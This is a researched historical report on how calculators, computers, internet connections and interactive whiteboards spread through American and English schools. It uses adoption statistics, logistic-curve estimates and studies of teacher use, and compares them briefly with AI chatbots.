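The College Board, which runs the SAT college-admission test and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, allowed calculators on AP Calculus in 1983 but banned them again a year later, saying they were unfair to students who didn't have one. According to Pitsch (1990), in *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring '94 Test*, the Board announced in October 1990 that the SAT would allow calculators from spring 1994, a decision delayed partly by questions about calculators. Some states allowed them sooner, but California banned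 them from its statewide tests as late as 1997.

| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | The HP-35 goes on sale | Everill |
| 1974 | 72% of a mixed sample oppose giving every seventh-grader a calculator | *Computational Skill Is Passe* |
| 1976 | The cheapest models cost $8 | Everill |
| 1977–78 | 75% to 85% of students own a calculator or have one available | Suydam |
| 1979 | 35% of Missouri teachers have used calculators in a mathematics class | Suydam |
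| 1980 | NCTM recommends calculators at all grade levels | Suydam |
| 1986 | Teachers protest at the NCTM conference | Rothman |
| 1986 | Connecticut becomes the first state to require calculators on a state test | Hack Education |
| 1990 | 47% of fourth-graders are never asked to use one in mathematics class | NCES |
| 1991–92 | New York allows, then requires, calculators on its Regents exams | Hack Education |
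| 1994 | The SAT allows calculators, and 87% of students bring one | Hack Education |

About six years after pocket calculators went on sale, most students owned one or could borrow one at home. NCTM recommended calculators for all grades two years later, and the SAT allowed them sixteen years after most students had access to one.

The last two lags depend heavily on the choice of end point. Official endorsement came four years before widespread ownership if we count NCTM's first encouragement in 1974, but ten years after it if we count the state school chiefs' vote. The lag to examinations falls to eight years if Connecticut's test is the end point. England had no lag to examinations. *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?* (Foxman and Duffin, 1997) reports that by 1978 most examination boards there allowed calculators in at least some mathematics papers for 16-year-olds. American actuaries,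 whose work depends on calculation, were not especially quick to allow calculators in their exams. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Significant Moments in the History of Calculators on CAS Exams* shows that candidates could use them on Part 4 in 1983 and on Parts 1 to 3 a year later.

Fairness explains only some of the American delay. A teacher can lend a calculator to the few students who lack one, but a national exam has thousands of such students. Yet 85% of 17-year-olds already had access to a calculator in 1978, and only 87% of SAT takers brought one in 1994. The groups differ because SAT takers were mostly applying to college, but the figures suggest that the College Board was not simply waiting for ownership to rise. Countryman and Wilson (1991), in *Living in a Mathematical World*, argued that fairness was a reason to require calculators. They wrote that optional use favoured students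 who could afford a good one, whereas a requirement would force districts to supply calculators, as districts already did with safe sports equipment.

Test makers also had to keep scores comparable from one version of a test to the next. They can do this by including the same questions, called an anchor, in both versions. If some students use calculators on the anchor questions, those questions may become easier, and a rise in scores no longer shows that students have improved. *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test* (Dorans and Lawrence, 1994) examined the effects of calculator use on question difficulty and score comparisons for the SAT. The College Board introduced calculators as part of a general revision of the test, which cost $20 million and took more than three years from announcement to first use.

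Examinations may also have held back other changes in teaching. F. Joe Crosswhite, then NCTM's president, complained to Education Week in 1985 that teachers taught to tests of low-level skills, and said schools were unlikely to drop obsolete material "until we get it out of the test". If tests were the main obstacle, mathematics teaching in England should have changed soon after 1978.

Calculators mostly did not change teaching. In 1982 a government committee under W. H. Cockcroft found that many teachers, even in secondary schools, were resisting them. Foxman and Duffin report that an international study in 1980–82 found calculators had negligible influence in all 19 participating countries. Fifteen years later they still saw no carefully planned integration in secondary schools, though calculators were easy to get there. By then the authorities had begun to withdraw calculators from some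 test papers. Exam rules can give teachers a reason not to change, but teachers would still need new lessons if the rules were relaxed.

### From optional gadget to required purchase

Graphing calculators, which draw the graph of an equation on a small screen, had more organised support. Franklin Demana and Bert Waits, of Ohio State University, had been teaching with graphing software on computers. Demana told Education Week that classrooms never had enough computers, that the computers weren't portable and often sat in separate labs, and that students rarely had one at home. The graphing calculators that appeared in the mid-1980s avoided all these problems. In 1995, about ten years after they came out, AP Calculus became the first exam to require one, according to HuffPost's *The Common High-School Tool That's Banned In College*. By the end of the decade, Ellington writes, they were standard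 in high-school mathematics, and textbooks included problems that students could not solve without one.

Texas Instruments entered the graphing calculator market after Hewlett-Packard and Casio, but it worked with teachers and textbook companies to produce lessons and training. Everill, drawing on a history by Keith Houston, says the company learned that teachers did not want the device to change quickly, because each change meant rewriting lessons. Its TI-84 Plus has stayed much the same since 2004. An outdated device also suits examiners because it has no internet connection. The basic calculator had arrived without similar investment in lessons and training, which is probably one reason so many teachers approved of it but left it out of their lessons.

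Families often paid for the graphing calculator, which cost from $50 to $175 in 2015. They no longer have to buy one for AP Calculus or the SAT, because the testing software for both exams includes one. The College Board's *AP Exams Calculator Policy* still requires a graphing calculator for parts of AP Calculus. The College Board's *SAT Calculator Policy* bans handheld models that can do symbolic algebra because they would interfere with what the test measures.

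### One task in one subject

It took six years for students to get calculators, mostly because the price had to fall first. Students who already have a phone or laptop can use a free chatbot without that wait. But a lower price does not remove the causes of the later delays. Adults disagreed about what children should learn to do unaided, teachers lacked materials and training, and test makers had to keep scores comparable.

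The comparison is weaker in other ways. A basic calculator only did arithmetic, so history and English teachers could ignore it, and mathematics teachers could still test mental arithmetic by collecting the calculators for an hour. AI can write essays as well as solve equations, so many more teachers have to respond to it. That could make schools act sooner, but many more people also have to agree on what to do.

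The basic calculator also did much the same job in 1994 as in 1974, so the College Board could deliberate for years and still be ruling on the same device. Everill thinks the analogy with AI is strained, partly because AI keeps changing while companies push it into homework. She also warns of survivorship bias, since people who cite the calculator as a precedent are choosing a technology that schools eventually accepted.

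## Desktop computers, 1977 to 2001

The Apple II and its first rivals went on sale in 1977, about the time that calculators reached most students' homes. A desktop computer was too expensive for most families and too bulky to carry to class, so schools had to buy their own, as they had with film projectors. They bought quickly, and by the late 1980s nearly every public school had at least one computer, but students who used them did so for only about an hour a week. Cuban, who feared that computers would repeat the cycle he had seen with film, radio and television, argued with other researchers for years about why students used them so little.

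### Almost every school, a few machines each

The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, reported in *Trends and Status of Computers in Schools* (1987) that the share of American schools with computers for teaching rose from about 18% in 1981 to almost 96% in 1986. The share was lower among private schools, at about 77%. According to the foreword of the agency's longer report on the subject, *Power On! New Tools for Teaching and Learning* (1988), schools had acquired computers rapidly, but most elements of teaching remained the same.

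The 1981 and 1986 figures imply a growth rate, r, of about 0.94 a year and a 10-to-90 time of a little under five years. A logistic curve through the two points gives 36% for 1982, close to the actual share of 37% reported in *Interactive Technology in Today's Classrooms*, a chapter of the 1988 report. Computers reached schools across the country about four times as fast as the practices Mort studied, but somewhat more slowly than modern mathematics spread among the superintendents of one county.

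The logistic curve fits less well towards the end. On such a curve, the share of holdouts that adopt each year keeps rising. For computers, that share peaked between 1983 and 1984, when 55% of the schools without a computer got one, so the last schools adopted more slowly than the curve predicts. Wealthier schools had bought first. In 1985 predominantly black elementary schools were less likely than predominantly white ones to have a computer, even after the Office allowed for income, school size and location. That gap had narrowed by 1988 because so few schools were left without one.

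A school counted as an adopter if it had even one computer. In the 1987–88 school year, nearly two in five elementary schools with computers had five or fewer, while about half of high schools with computers had at least 21. A class of thirty needs 15 computers to work in pairs, but in 1985 only half of the high schools with computers, and 6% of the elementary schools, had that many in any one room. Schools spread the machines thinly on purpose. The education scholar James Guthrie complained in 1988 that the aim was to give each student "an equal, if inadequate, number of minutes each day on the computer".

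### An hour a week

*Computers Meet Classroom; Classroom Wins* (Cuban, 1992) reported 125 students per computer in 1981 and 18 in 1991. The first number is probably too low. Public schools had about 40 million students, so one computer for every 125 would mean 320,000 machines, or about 21 in each of the 15,000 schools that had any. Even in 1987–88, only a fifth of schools with computers had that many. The 125 may cover only students whose schools had a computer, in which case access improved by more than the drop from 125 to 18. *Techno-Reformers and Classroom Teachers* (Cuban, 1996) gave 125 as the figure for 1984, although market researchers had counted about 64 students per computer for that year.

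These ratios are easier to interpret as time. In a 30-hour school week, 30 students sharing one computer can have at most an hour each, if it is never idle. The third column below gives this maximum for each ratio, and the fourth gives the time that students who used computers reportedly spent on them.

| Year | Students per computer | Hours a week available to each student | Hours a week reported by source | Source |
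|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 92 | 0.3 | – | *Interactive Technology in Today's Classrooms* |
| 1987 | 31 | 1.0 | about 1 | *Interactive Technology in Today's Classrooms* |
| 1991 | 18 | 1.7 | a little over 1 | Cuban |
| 1995 | 9 | 3.3 | 1 to 2 | Cuban |

In 1987, schools had only enough computers to give every student an hour a week. Only about 15 million students, roughly a third, used them, so an hour per user averaged out to about twenty minutes across all students. Students used the computers in school labs for just over three hours a day in 1985, leaving them idle for nearly half the school day. So even in the 1980s, a shortage of computers only partly explained the low use. By 1995, the number of computers per student had more than tripled, while the time each user spent on them had at most doubled.

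Computer counts also overstate access. Cuban cited an analyst's estimate in 1996 that 80% of school computers lacked hard drives and network connections. A teacher with one of these had to keep programs and students' work on dozens of floppy disks.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that by 1985 students divided that hour about evenly between drill, programming and everything else, including word processing. Elementary students, low-achieving students and those in poorer schools mostly did drill, while high-achieving students did more programming and problem solving. Two decades of studies had found that drill raised test scores. It also suited the federal programme for disadvantaged students, which was already teaching basic skills and had spent over $89 million on computers since 1980. In high schools the computer often became a subject in its own right. Eleventh-graders seldom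 used computers in academic courses, and when they did, it was often to learn about computers.

### Why video recorders were easier

Video recorders spread nearly as fast. The share of public schools using them for teaching rose from 31% in 1982 to 91% in 1987, which implies that going from 10% to 90% took about seven years.

Video recorders solved the timetable problem that had hampered school radio and television, because a school could tape a programme and show it to a class later. The teacher could watch it in advance, wait until the class reached the topic, show only the useful ten minutes and stop the tape for questions. A high-school teacher with five groups taking the same course could show it five times.

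A school also needed far fewer video recorders than computers, because one recorder and one television served a class of thirty, while one computer served only a student or two. Some teachers with a single computer connected it to a large screen and taught the whole class from it, much as they would with a video recorder.

Teachers decided whether to use the machines that school boards and administrators chose to buy. In 1996 Cuban listed the questions teachers ask about a machine. They want to know whether it is simple enough to learn quickly, whether it works in more than one situation, how often it breaks down and who will repair it. They also ask whether the benefit to students justifies the time spent learning to use it, and whether it will disrupt the class or weaken the teacher's authority. He thought that for most teachers the video recorder, overhead projector and photocopier passed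 this test, and that the computer failed it.

Passing the test did not guarantee heavy use. Cuban wrote in 1992 that teachers used videocassettes sparingly, and the 91% figure does not measure how often schools used their recorders.

### Two high schools in Silicon Valley

If teachers made little use of computers because they had too few, teachers in well-equipped schools should have used them more. Cuban, Kirkpatrick and Peck (2001), in *High Access and Low Use of Technologies in High School Classrooms*, studied two such schools in Silicon Valley, where enthusiasm for computers was at its highest. They interviewed teachers, students and administrators, watched lessons, read school documents and surveyed teachers and students. Watching lessons mattered because teachers asked about a fashionable technology may exaggerate how much they use it.

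One of the schools, which Cuban called Las Montanas, had ten computer labs. According to eSchool News (2013), about 44% of its students came from low-income families, and its staff hoped to turn it into a high-tech magnet school where students learned through projects that combined subjects. Cuban and two graduate students spent the 1998–99 school year there.

The equipment seldom led to widespread use at either school. Most teachers used computers in class occasionally or never. Cuban and colleagues found that when teachers did use them, the computers more often supported their existing way of teaching than changed it. In his book on the subject, Cuban estimated that academic work on computers took up less than 10% of teaching time and that only about 5% of teachers regularly used computers imaginatively. Education Week (2001) reported these estimates alongside a survey in which 83% of students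 gave their schools an A or a B for computer availability.

Two schools are too few to show how common the pattern was, but they are enough to refute the idea that buying equipment is sufficient to get teachers to use it regularly. The evidence doesn't establish whether the teachers had good reasons for using it so little.

### Why teachers held back

Cuban thought teachers who stayed with the textbook were making a sensible choice. An American high-school teacher sees one group of 25 to 35 students after another, each for less than an hour, and has to keep order, cover the syllabus and prepare everyone for tests. A lesson that uses computers takes longer to set up than a lecture, is harder to supervise and may fail because of a fault the teacher can't fix.

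Expert advice also kept changing. In a 1999 commentary in Education Week, Cuban recalled that in the early 1980s business leaders wanted students to become "computer literate", which meant learning to program in BASIC. By 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment was describing the computer as a tool for every subject. A teacher who had spent a summer learning BASIC might reasonably have waited to see whether the advice would change again.

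In Education Week in 1997, Cuban also asked why professors at Stanford, his own university, made the same limited use of computers in class as schoolteachers did. The professors had had two decades of machines, software, technical help and training, which the schoolteachers had lacked. This is good evidence that equipment and training are not enough. But it fits poorly with his own explanation, because professors don't have to prepare students for state tests or manage a class of thirty teenagers. He later told Inside Higher Ed that universities reward research more than teaching. That may explain professors' limited use of computers, but schoolteachers had no such incentive.

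Other researchers thought access was still the problem. *Examining 25 Years of Technology in U.S. Education*, an article in a computing journal, analysed surveys of more than 4,000 teachers from the 2000–01 school year, when schools had one computer for every five students. In the surveys, 42% of teachers had their students use computers for less than 15 minutes a week. Older teachers were no different from the rest, but 60% of all teachers had at most one computer in their classroom, and 65% could get into a computer lab no more than once a week. Among teachers with more than ten computers in the room, only 3% had students use them for less than 90 minutes a week.

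That last figure is a poor guide to what a history teacher would do with ten computers. According to the article, these teachers mostly taught computing, or business courses built around office software. They had computers because their subject required them. The sample was also weak. In Nebraska, for example, about one educator in twenty responded.

Henry Becker of the University of California, Irvine, had better data in *Findings from the Teaching, Learning, and Computing Survey* (2000). He used a 1998 survey of over 4,000 teachers in more than 1,100 schools, including a nationally representative sample of 2,251 who taught fourth to twelfth grade. About 75% of the schools took part, and nearly 70% of their teachers returned a 20-page questionnaire. He counted a teacher as a frequent user if a typical student had used a computer in class more than 20 times in about 30 weeks.

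| Teachers | Share whose students used computers frequently in class |
|---|---|
| Computing and business | more than half |
| Vocational subjects | about two-fifths |
| Elementary, one class all day | about two-fifths |
| Secondary English | 24% |
| Secondary science | about 17% |
| Secondary social studies | about 13% |
| Secondary mathematics | about 11% |

These shares may be too high, because each teacher answered about the class where they felt they most often achieved their goals. Even so, Becker agreed with Cuban that frequent users were a small minority in academic subjects. He disagreed with Cuban about whether this had to continue, and he measured several of the conditions in dispute.

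The timetable mattered somewhat. Among secondary academic teachers, 19% of those in schools with lessons of 90 minutes or more were frequent users, compared with 15% in schools with ordinary periods. This gap probably understates the effect, because classes with long lessons may meet on only half as many days, which would give their teachers far fewer chances to reach 20 occasions. Pressure to cover the syllabus had a clearer effect. Of the one in thirteen teachers who covered a few topics in depth, 29% were frequent users, about twice the share among those who covered many.

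The location of the computers mattered more than the number. Teachers with five to eight computers in their own classroom were twice as likely to be frequent users as teachers who took classes to a shared room with at least 15. Becker gives the example of twelve science teachers, each with five classes, who share one lab. Each of the sixty classes can use it at most once a fortnight, on a date fixed well in advance, which makes it nearly impossible to use a computer when a question comes up. The Silicon Valley study is therefore a weaker test of high access, since ten labs at Las Montanas did not put a computer within reach during an ordinary lesson.

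Becker found that a lack of technical skill was holding teachers back, though Cuban had argued that it was not. The quarter of teachers who knew most about computers had their students use three times as many types of software as the quarter who knew least. But both groups made about equal use of skills-practice software, which needed little expertise and no change in teaching.

The remaining condition was what teachers believed about learning. Becker asked teachers 13 questions to measure how strongly they held the constructivist view that students come to understand something by working it out and connecting it with what they already know. Teachers who hold this view tend to prefer projects and discussion to explanation and drill. Among all academic teachers, 29% had students use word processing in at least ten lessons a year. The share was 44% in the most constructivist quarter, and 76%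 among teachers in that quarter who also had at least five computers in the room and at least average computer skills. For other software, excluding drill games, the shares were 28%, 37% and 56%.

When the factors are added in that order, beliefs account for 15 percentage points of the rise in word processing, and equipment and skill together account for 32, though the split might differ if equipment came first. These figures don't establish cause, because a teacher who wanted to use computers would be more likely to ask for five of them and learn how they worked. Using computers might also change beliefs. In an earlier study of 441 teachers at unusually well-equipped schools, Becker and a colleague found that over 70% of those who regularly used computers with students said they had become more willing to be taught by students, compared with under 30% of those who did not.

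In 1999, Peggy Ertmer of Purdue University proposed sorting these conditions into two kinds of barriers. First-order barriers are external to the teacher, such as missing equipment, training or support, while second-order barriers are the teacher's own, chiefly beliefs about how students learn. Schools can remove first-order barriers with money, without teachers having to change how they teach. In *Teacher Pedagogical Beliefs* (2005), she judged that schools had nearly met Becker's other conditions and that only beliefs remained unresolved.

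### When equipment became plentiful

These explanations are hard to tell apart while computers are scarce, because all of them predict low use. Their predictions differ once every student can have a computer. If access and training were the obstacle, use should rise and teaching should change with it. *Examining 25 Years of Technology in U.S. Education* called it a "safe bet" that education would change once each child had a palm-sized computer. If Cuban was right, teachers would adopt only what helped with the lessons they already gave. If Ertmer was right, more equipment would lead to more use, but many teachers would stop short of uses that required them to teach in a way they didn't believe in.

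Cuban's forecasts of computer use changed over time. In 1992 he predicted slow growth in the 1990s, with teachers gradually mixing whole-class teaching and more independent work. By 2000, in a manuscript that Becker quotes, he expected "deeply embedded factors" to keep limiting widespread classroom use.

Between 2008 and 2011 he went back to Las Montanas, which by then had a one-to-one laptop programme. In a blog post reprinted in Big Education Ape's *A Researcher’s Dilemma* (2012), he reported that technology use had increased substantially since 1998–99, though unevenly across subjects. He based this on student surveys, sign-out sheets for the mobile equipment and many hours in classrooms. The people who had blamed poor access were right about the amount of use, and his later pessimism about it was wrong.

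He was right about the kind of use, and they were wrong. *Why Ed Tech Is Not Transforming How Teachers Teach* (Herold, 2015) quotes his conclusion that all but a few of the school's teachers relied on "a familiar repertoire of instructional approaches", such as lectures and discussions, though they now used slides for the lectures and prepared them more efficiently. A national survey of 3,159 teachers in 2009 found much the same. Most said their students sometimes or often used technology to practise basic skills (69%), do research on the internet (66%) or write (61%). Far fewer said their students used it to conduct experiments (25%), design and make a product (13%) or contribute to a blog or wiki (9%). At many of the 21 Texas middle schools that received training and laptops for everyone, teachers still seemed to find the technology more valuable to themselves than to their students.

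Training and support still mattered. *Technology and Equity in Schooling* (Warschauer, Knobel and Stone, 2004) compared Californian high schools with similar numbers of students per computer and found worse conditions for using the computers in schools serving poorer students. Those schools had patchier technical and human support, more pressure to raise test scores and more students without reliable access at home.

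Teachers often say that computers have greatly changed their work. In *The Teacher-Researcher Gap Between Which Classroom Changes Matter*, Cuban compares them with "Mrs. Oublier", a Californian teacher whom a researcher observed after the state introduced a new mathematics syllabus in the 1980s. She said she had revolutionised her teaching, but the researcher saw her seat students in small groups, as the reformers wanted, and then call on individuals for the right answer. Cuban accepts that such teachers made many real changes, which researchers discount because they are looking for the fundamental change that policymakers intended. The verdict that integration failed therefore depends partly on measuring teachers against student-led projects, a goal that many of them never adopted.

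It is harder to tell whether working conditions or beliefs limited the change, because a school that buys laptops usually changes neither. Herold's examples support different answers. Scott Bacon, an economics teacher in Delaware, had received training and wanted his lessons to be more student-centred, so his beliefs were not the obstacle. But when he tried having half the class respond to a radio report on paper and half in an online forum, he found that juggling the equipment "felt crazy" and took far more work than handing out notecards. In a study of struggling elementary schools, first-graders made significant gains in identifying letters with an iPad app, but their teachers were reluctant to keep using it, largely because they believed that young children should learn by touch.

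## Wiring the classrooms, 1994 to 2005

A missing internet connection is one of Ertmer's first-order barriers, the kind that schools can remove with money. In 1995, only 8% of the computers in American public schools were online. By 2005, 97% of the computers used for teaching were. The federal government helped pay for the connections and surveyed schools almost every year as they went online.

### Schools first, then classrooms

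In 1994 the government committed to helping every school and classroom get online by 2000. To track progress, NCES began surveying a new national sample of about 1,000 public schools each year, according to its *Internet Access in Public Schools and Classrooms* (1999). NCES's *Internet Access in U.S. Public Schools and Classrooms* (2005) reports that about 92% of the schools replied in 2003. These figures are therefore much more reliable than most of the earlier counts of projectors and radios.

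The table below gives the results from NCES's *Public schools and instructional rooms with internet access, by selected school characteristics* (2009). "Rooms" means classrooms, computer labs and libraries. In the richest group of schools, fewer than 35% of students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, and in the poorest group at least 75% did. The fourth column shows values from a logistic curve drawn through the 1995 and 2002 figures for all rooms.

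| Year | Schools online | Rooms online | Logistic curve for rooms | Rooms, richest schools | Rooms, poorest schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 35% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| 1995 | 50% | 8% | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| 1996 | 65% | 14% | 15% | 17% | 5% |
| 1997 | 78% | 27% | 26% | 33% | 14% |
| 1998 | 89% | 51% | 41% | 57% | 38% |
| 1999 | 95% | 64% | 59% | 73% | 38% |
| 2000 | 98% | 77% | 74% | 82% | 60% |
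| 2001 | 99% | 87% | 85% | 90% | 79% |
| 2002 | 99% | 92% | 92% | 93% | 89% |
| 2003 | 100% | 93% | 96% | 95% | 90% |
| 2005 | 100% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 91% |

The government came close to its goal for schools but missed its goal for classrooms, nearly a quarter of which were still offline in 2000. Half of schools had a connection by 1995, but classrooms did not reach that share until 1998.

A room could count as online with a single connected computer. *Availability of Technology For Instructional Purposes*, a chapter of a federal report on a 1999 teacher survey, found that among teachers with computers in their classrooms, about a third had none online, about half had one, and 17% had more. Across all public schools, there were 12 students for each connected computer in 1998 and just under 4 in 2005. In a 30-hour school week, that raised the most time each student could spend online from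 two and a half hours to nearly eight.

### The 10-to-90 time, worked twice

The figures for rooms suit the logistic formula, because they start near zero and end near the top. In 1995, 8% of rooms were online, and in 2002, 92% were:

r = [ln(0.92/0.08) − ln(0.08/0.92)] / 7 = [2.44 − (−2.44)] / 7 ≈ 0.70 a year

The 10-to-90 time is 4.39 divided by r, or about 6.3 years. Using the first and last surveys instead, with 3% in 1994 and 94% in 2005, gives a slower rate:

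r = [ln(0.94/0.06) − ln(0.03/0.97)] / 11 = [2.75 − (−3.48)] / 11 ≈ 0.566 a year

That makes the 10-to-90 time about 7.8 years, a year and a half longer, from the same series of surveys.

The shorter estimate is the better one, and the table allows a check without the formula. The share of rooms online passed 10% about a third of the way from the 1995 survey to the 1996 one, and 90% a little over halfway from 2001 to 2002, a gap of 6.3 years. The other estimate is longer because the share rose by only two points between 2002 and 2005. The formula assumes that every room will eventually have a connection, so it treats this levelling off as slow growth throughout. The longer estimate is also sensitive to sampling error in figures near 100%. The 2005 figure has a margin of error of about two and a half points either way, which could put the estimate anywhere from 7.1 to 8.3 years.

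The internet took slightly longer to spread through schools than computers had. The share of schools with at least one connection rose from 35% in 1994 to 95% in 1999, which implies that going from 10% to 90% took about six years, compared with a little under five for a school's first computer in the 1980s. Classroom connections spread at almost the same pace about three years later, which was quick for work that required running cable through old buildings.

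### The E-rate

Much of the money came from the E-rate ("education rate"), a discount that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created under the Telecommunications Act of 1996. To get it, a school wrote a technology plan, invited bids and chose a supplier, according to *Telecommunications* (2005), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The school then paid part of the bill and the E-rate paid the rest.

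The E-rate discount ranged from 20% to 90%, depending on how many students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, and many rural schools got slightly more. In an example from Education Next's *World Wide Wonder?*, an urban school buying $1,000 of approved equipment would pay $400 if 35% to 49% of its students qualified, and $100 if more than 75% did. The E-rate covered phone service, internet access, and the wiring, routers and servers inside the building. Schools had to find other money for computers and software.

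Telephone companies paid for the programme through a compulsory levy, which many of them added to customers' bills. The FCC capped spending at $2.25 billion a year, while public schools spent $3.3 billion on computers in 1999, including software, training and networks. Requests still usually exceeded the money available. The FCC decided to collect only $1.28 billion in 1998, when schools and libraries had asked for $2.02 billion, partly to appease critics in Congress, according to Education Week's *Ed-Tech Policy* (1998). Requests reached $4.2 billion in 2004. Phone and internet services were funded first, and any remaining money went to internal wiring, starting with the poorest applicants.

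By early 2005 the programme had committed more than $13 billion, or about $4,000 per public-school room, though some of the money went to libraries and private schools. Some suppliers cheated, including one that in 2004 admitted rigging bids and committing wire fraud, and accepted fines and other payments totalling over $20 million.

The E-rate cannot have paid for the first half of the rise. Its administrators issued their first funding commitments in late November 1998, according to GAO's *Schools and Libraries Program*, and NCES's survey that autumn found 51% of rooms online. The share of rooms online was rising steeply before any federal discount existed, although some schools may have begun wiring early because they expected one. In 2005 GAO complained that the FCC still could not say how much of the increase its programme had caused.

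### Rich and poor schools

The poorest schools started only slightly behind, because in 1994 hardly any classroom had a connection. The gap then widened as richer schools got connected first. By 1999, 73% of classrooms in the richest group of schools were online, compared with 38% in the poorest. By 2005 the gap had shrunk to five points, with 96% online in the richest group and 91% in the poorest.

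The poorest schools were never many years behind the richest. They reached 73% during the school year that began in 2000, less than two years after the richest schools did. Two S-curves two years apart will always show a wide gap in the middle and a narrow one at each end, so a survey taken halfway through can't distinguish a short delay from permanent exclusion. The poorest schools did catch up, with the help of the largest discounts. Their share of rooms online did not rise between 1998 and 1999, then jumped by 22 points in a year. That would fit a programme that approved its first grants in the winter of 1998 and paid for months of building work, although the samples of poor schools were small enough that some of the pause could be chance.

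### What the subsidy did in California

In *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, Goolsbee and Guryan (2006) tried to isolate the E-rate's effect using data on every public school in California from 1996 to 2000. California was the only state with full records of school internet access from before the programme. They estimated the share of classrooms online by dividing the number of connected classrooms by the number of teachers.

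The researchers could not just compare schools with large and small discounts, because the schools with large discounts were poorer and had more catching up to do. Instead, they looked at how each school's growth in connections changed once the discounts began, and controlled separately for its share of poor students. They could distinguish the effect of the discount from that of poverty partly because the discount rose in steps. An urban school where 49% of students qualified for subsidized lunches got 60% off, while one where 50% qualified got 80% off, so the second paid half as much even though its students were hardly any poorer.

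Schools with larger discounts sped up their wiring more. Goolsbee and Guryan estimated that without the subsidy, the average school would have had about 40% of its classrooms online by 2000–01, rather than the actual 66%. Rural schools responded less than urban ones, perhaps because high-speed lines cost more or were unavailable in rural areas. High schools responded less than primary and middle schools.

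In 1996–97, 17% of California's classrooms were online. A rise to 66% in four years, with the subsidy, implies that going from 10% to 90% would take about eight years, while a rise to 40%, without the subsidy, implies about fifteen. These estimates suggest that the subsidy roughly halved the time.

A simple extrapolation suggests a much smaller effect for the E-rate. The share of classrooms online rose from 17% to 26% in the year before the first grants, and a logistic curve through those two points reaches 64% by 2000–01, almost exactly what happened with the subsidy. Two points make a weak forecast, and schools already knew in 1997–98 that discounts were coming. Still, the statewide totals alone give no reason to think the programme sped up connections. The evidence that it did comes from comparing schools with different discounts. That comparison is good evidence that the money shifted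 connections towards poorer schools, but weaker evidence that it raised the total.

Richard Riley, the education secretary, had said the E-rate "must show that it really makes a difference in the classroom". Goolsbee and Guryan tested this using each school's results on the Stanford Achievement Test in six subjects, including mathematics, reading and science. They compared average scores and the shares of students above a low and a high national benchmark. A year after the subsidy, none of the effects differed from zero by more than chance would explain. For a typical district, they could rule out a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The estimates after two years were even smaller. They also found no significant effect on dropout rates or on how many students took advanced classes.

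The study shows that the E-rate did not raise a school's scores much within two years, but it can't exclude a sizeable benefit in the newly connected classrooms. Only about a quarter of a school's classrooms were online because of the subsidy, so even a large gain in those rooms, of nearly 0.4 standard deviations, would average out to less than 0.1 across the school. The study also had no data on whether anyone used the connections. In Education Next, Goolsbee and Guryan called it "equally plausible" that people had not.

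They added that almost 80% of E-rate money went on internal connections, including cabling, and that schools could have used cheap wireless networks instead by waiting a few years.

### Who used it in 1999

In spring 1999, NCES surveyed public-school teachers about their use of computers and the internet. *Teachers' Tools for the 21st Century* (Smerdon, Cronen and colleagues, 2000) reports that 51% of teachers with computers at school assigned students at least some internet research. NCES's *Teacher Use of Computers and the Internet in Public Schools* (2000) reports that 30% did so to a "moderate or large extent." The share who assigned at least some was 61% in the richest schools and 35% in the poorest.

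When asked about computers and the internet together, 53% of teachers said they used them for instruction during class time. Education Week's survey that year found that 61% of teachers used the internet to enhance instruction, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Computer learning no panacea yet study shows* (1999). That figure may include teachers who looked things up while planning a lesson, which 59% of teachers in the federal survey did at school. Neither the 53% nor the 61% figure measures how often teachers used the internet.

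Most teachers said that a shortage of computers (78%) and a lack of time away from class to learn how to use them (82%) were barriers to using them in teaching. Only a third felt well prepared to teach with them. Over the previous three years, 77% had received the equivalent of four days' training or less. Of those with no training, 30% used computers or the internet in class, compared with 71% of those with more than 32 hours, though keen teachers probably signed up for more training.

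NCES (2002) separated the effect of a classroom connection from the effect of support, meaning that both training and technical help were available. The figures below show the share of teachers who used computers or the internet during lessons.

| | Without both kinds of support | With both kinds of support |
|---|---|---|
| No internet in the classroom | 37% | 40% |
| Internet in the classroom | 52% | 68% |

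Teachers with a connection were considerably more likely to use the technology if they also had support, but support made little difference to teachers without a connection. The difference between rich and poor schools disappeared among teachers who had everything. Only 43% of teachers had everything, and about a third of those still did not use computers or the internet in class.

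## Whiteboards, laptops and phones, 2000 to 2022

Teachers in England took much more readily to the interactive whiteboard, a large board at the front of the classroom onto which a projector displays a computer's screen. The teacher controls the computer by touching the board. Schools bought the whiteboards with government help, much as American schools had done with their wiring. In the same two decades, Maine, Los Angeles and Peru set out to give each student a laptop or tablet, while students brought in phones without schools asking them to.

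### Whiteboards in England

Government surveys tracked the whiteboards almost from the start. In the table below, the 2004 figures and the 2003 share come from *ICT in Schools Survey 2004* (Prior and Hall, 2004), and the rest come from *Harnessing Technology schools survey 2007* (Kitchen, Finch and Sinclair, 2007).

| Year | Primary schools with a whiteboard | Average number per primary school | Average number per secondary school |
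|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 39% | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 2003 | 48% | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 2004 | 63% | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 2005 | 91% | 6.1 | 18 |
| 2007 | at least 98% | 8.0 | 22 |

A logistic curve through the 2002 and 2005 shares gives a 10-to-90 time of just under five years, about the same as for the first computers in American schools. But the curve predicts 80% for 2004, when the actual share was 63%, so most of the growth came later than the curve implies. The switch between surveys may explain part of the jump in 2005, but it can't explain all of it, because Kitchen and colleagues' own averages show the number of whiteboards per primary school quadrupling between 2003 and 2005.

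In 2003–04 the government gave £10 million for whiteboards in primary schools in 21 local authorities. *Evaluation of the Primary Schools Whiteboard Expansion Project* (Somekh, Haldane and colleagues, 2007) reports that the authorities negotiated special prices and schools added their own money, so the schools installed about twice as many whiteboards as the grant paid for. In 2004 the education secretary, Charles Clarke, announced another £25 million for school technology and promised a whiteboard in every classroom of "every school of the future", according to Teach Secondary's *The future of interactive whiteboards*. Installers struggled to keep up, and in most of the schools that Somekh and colleagues studied closely, they had mounted the boards too high for the youngest children to use easily.

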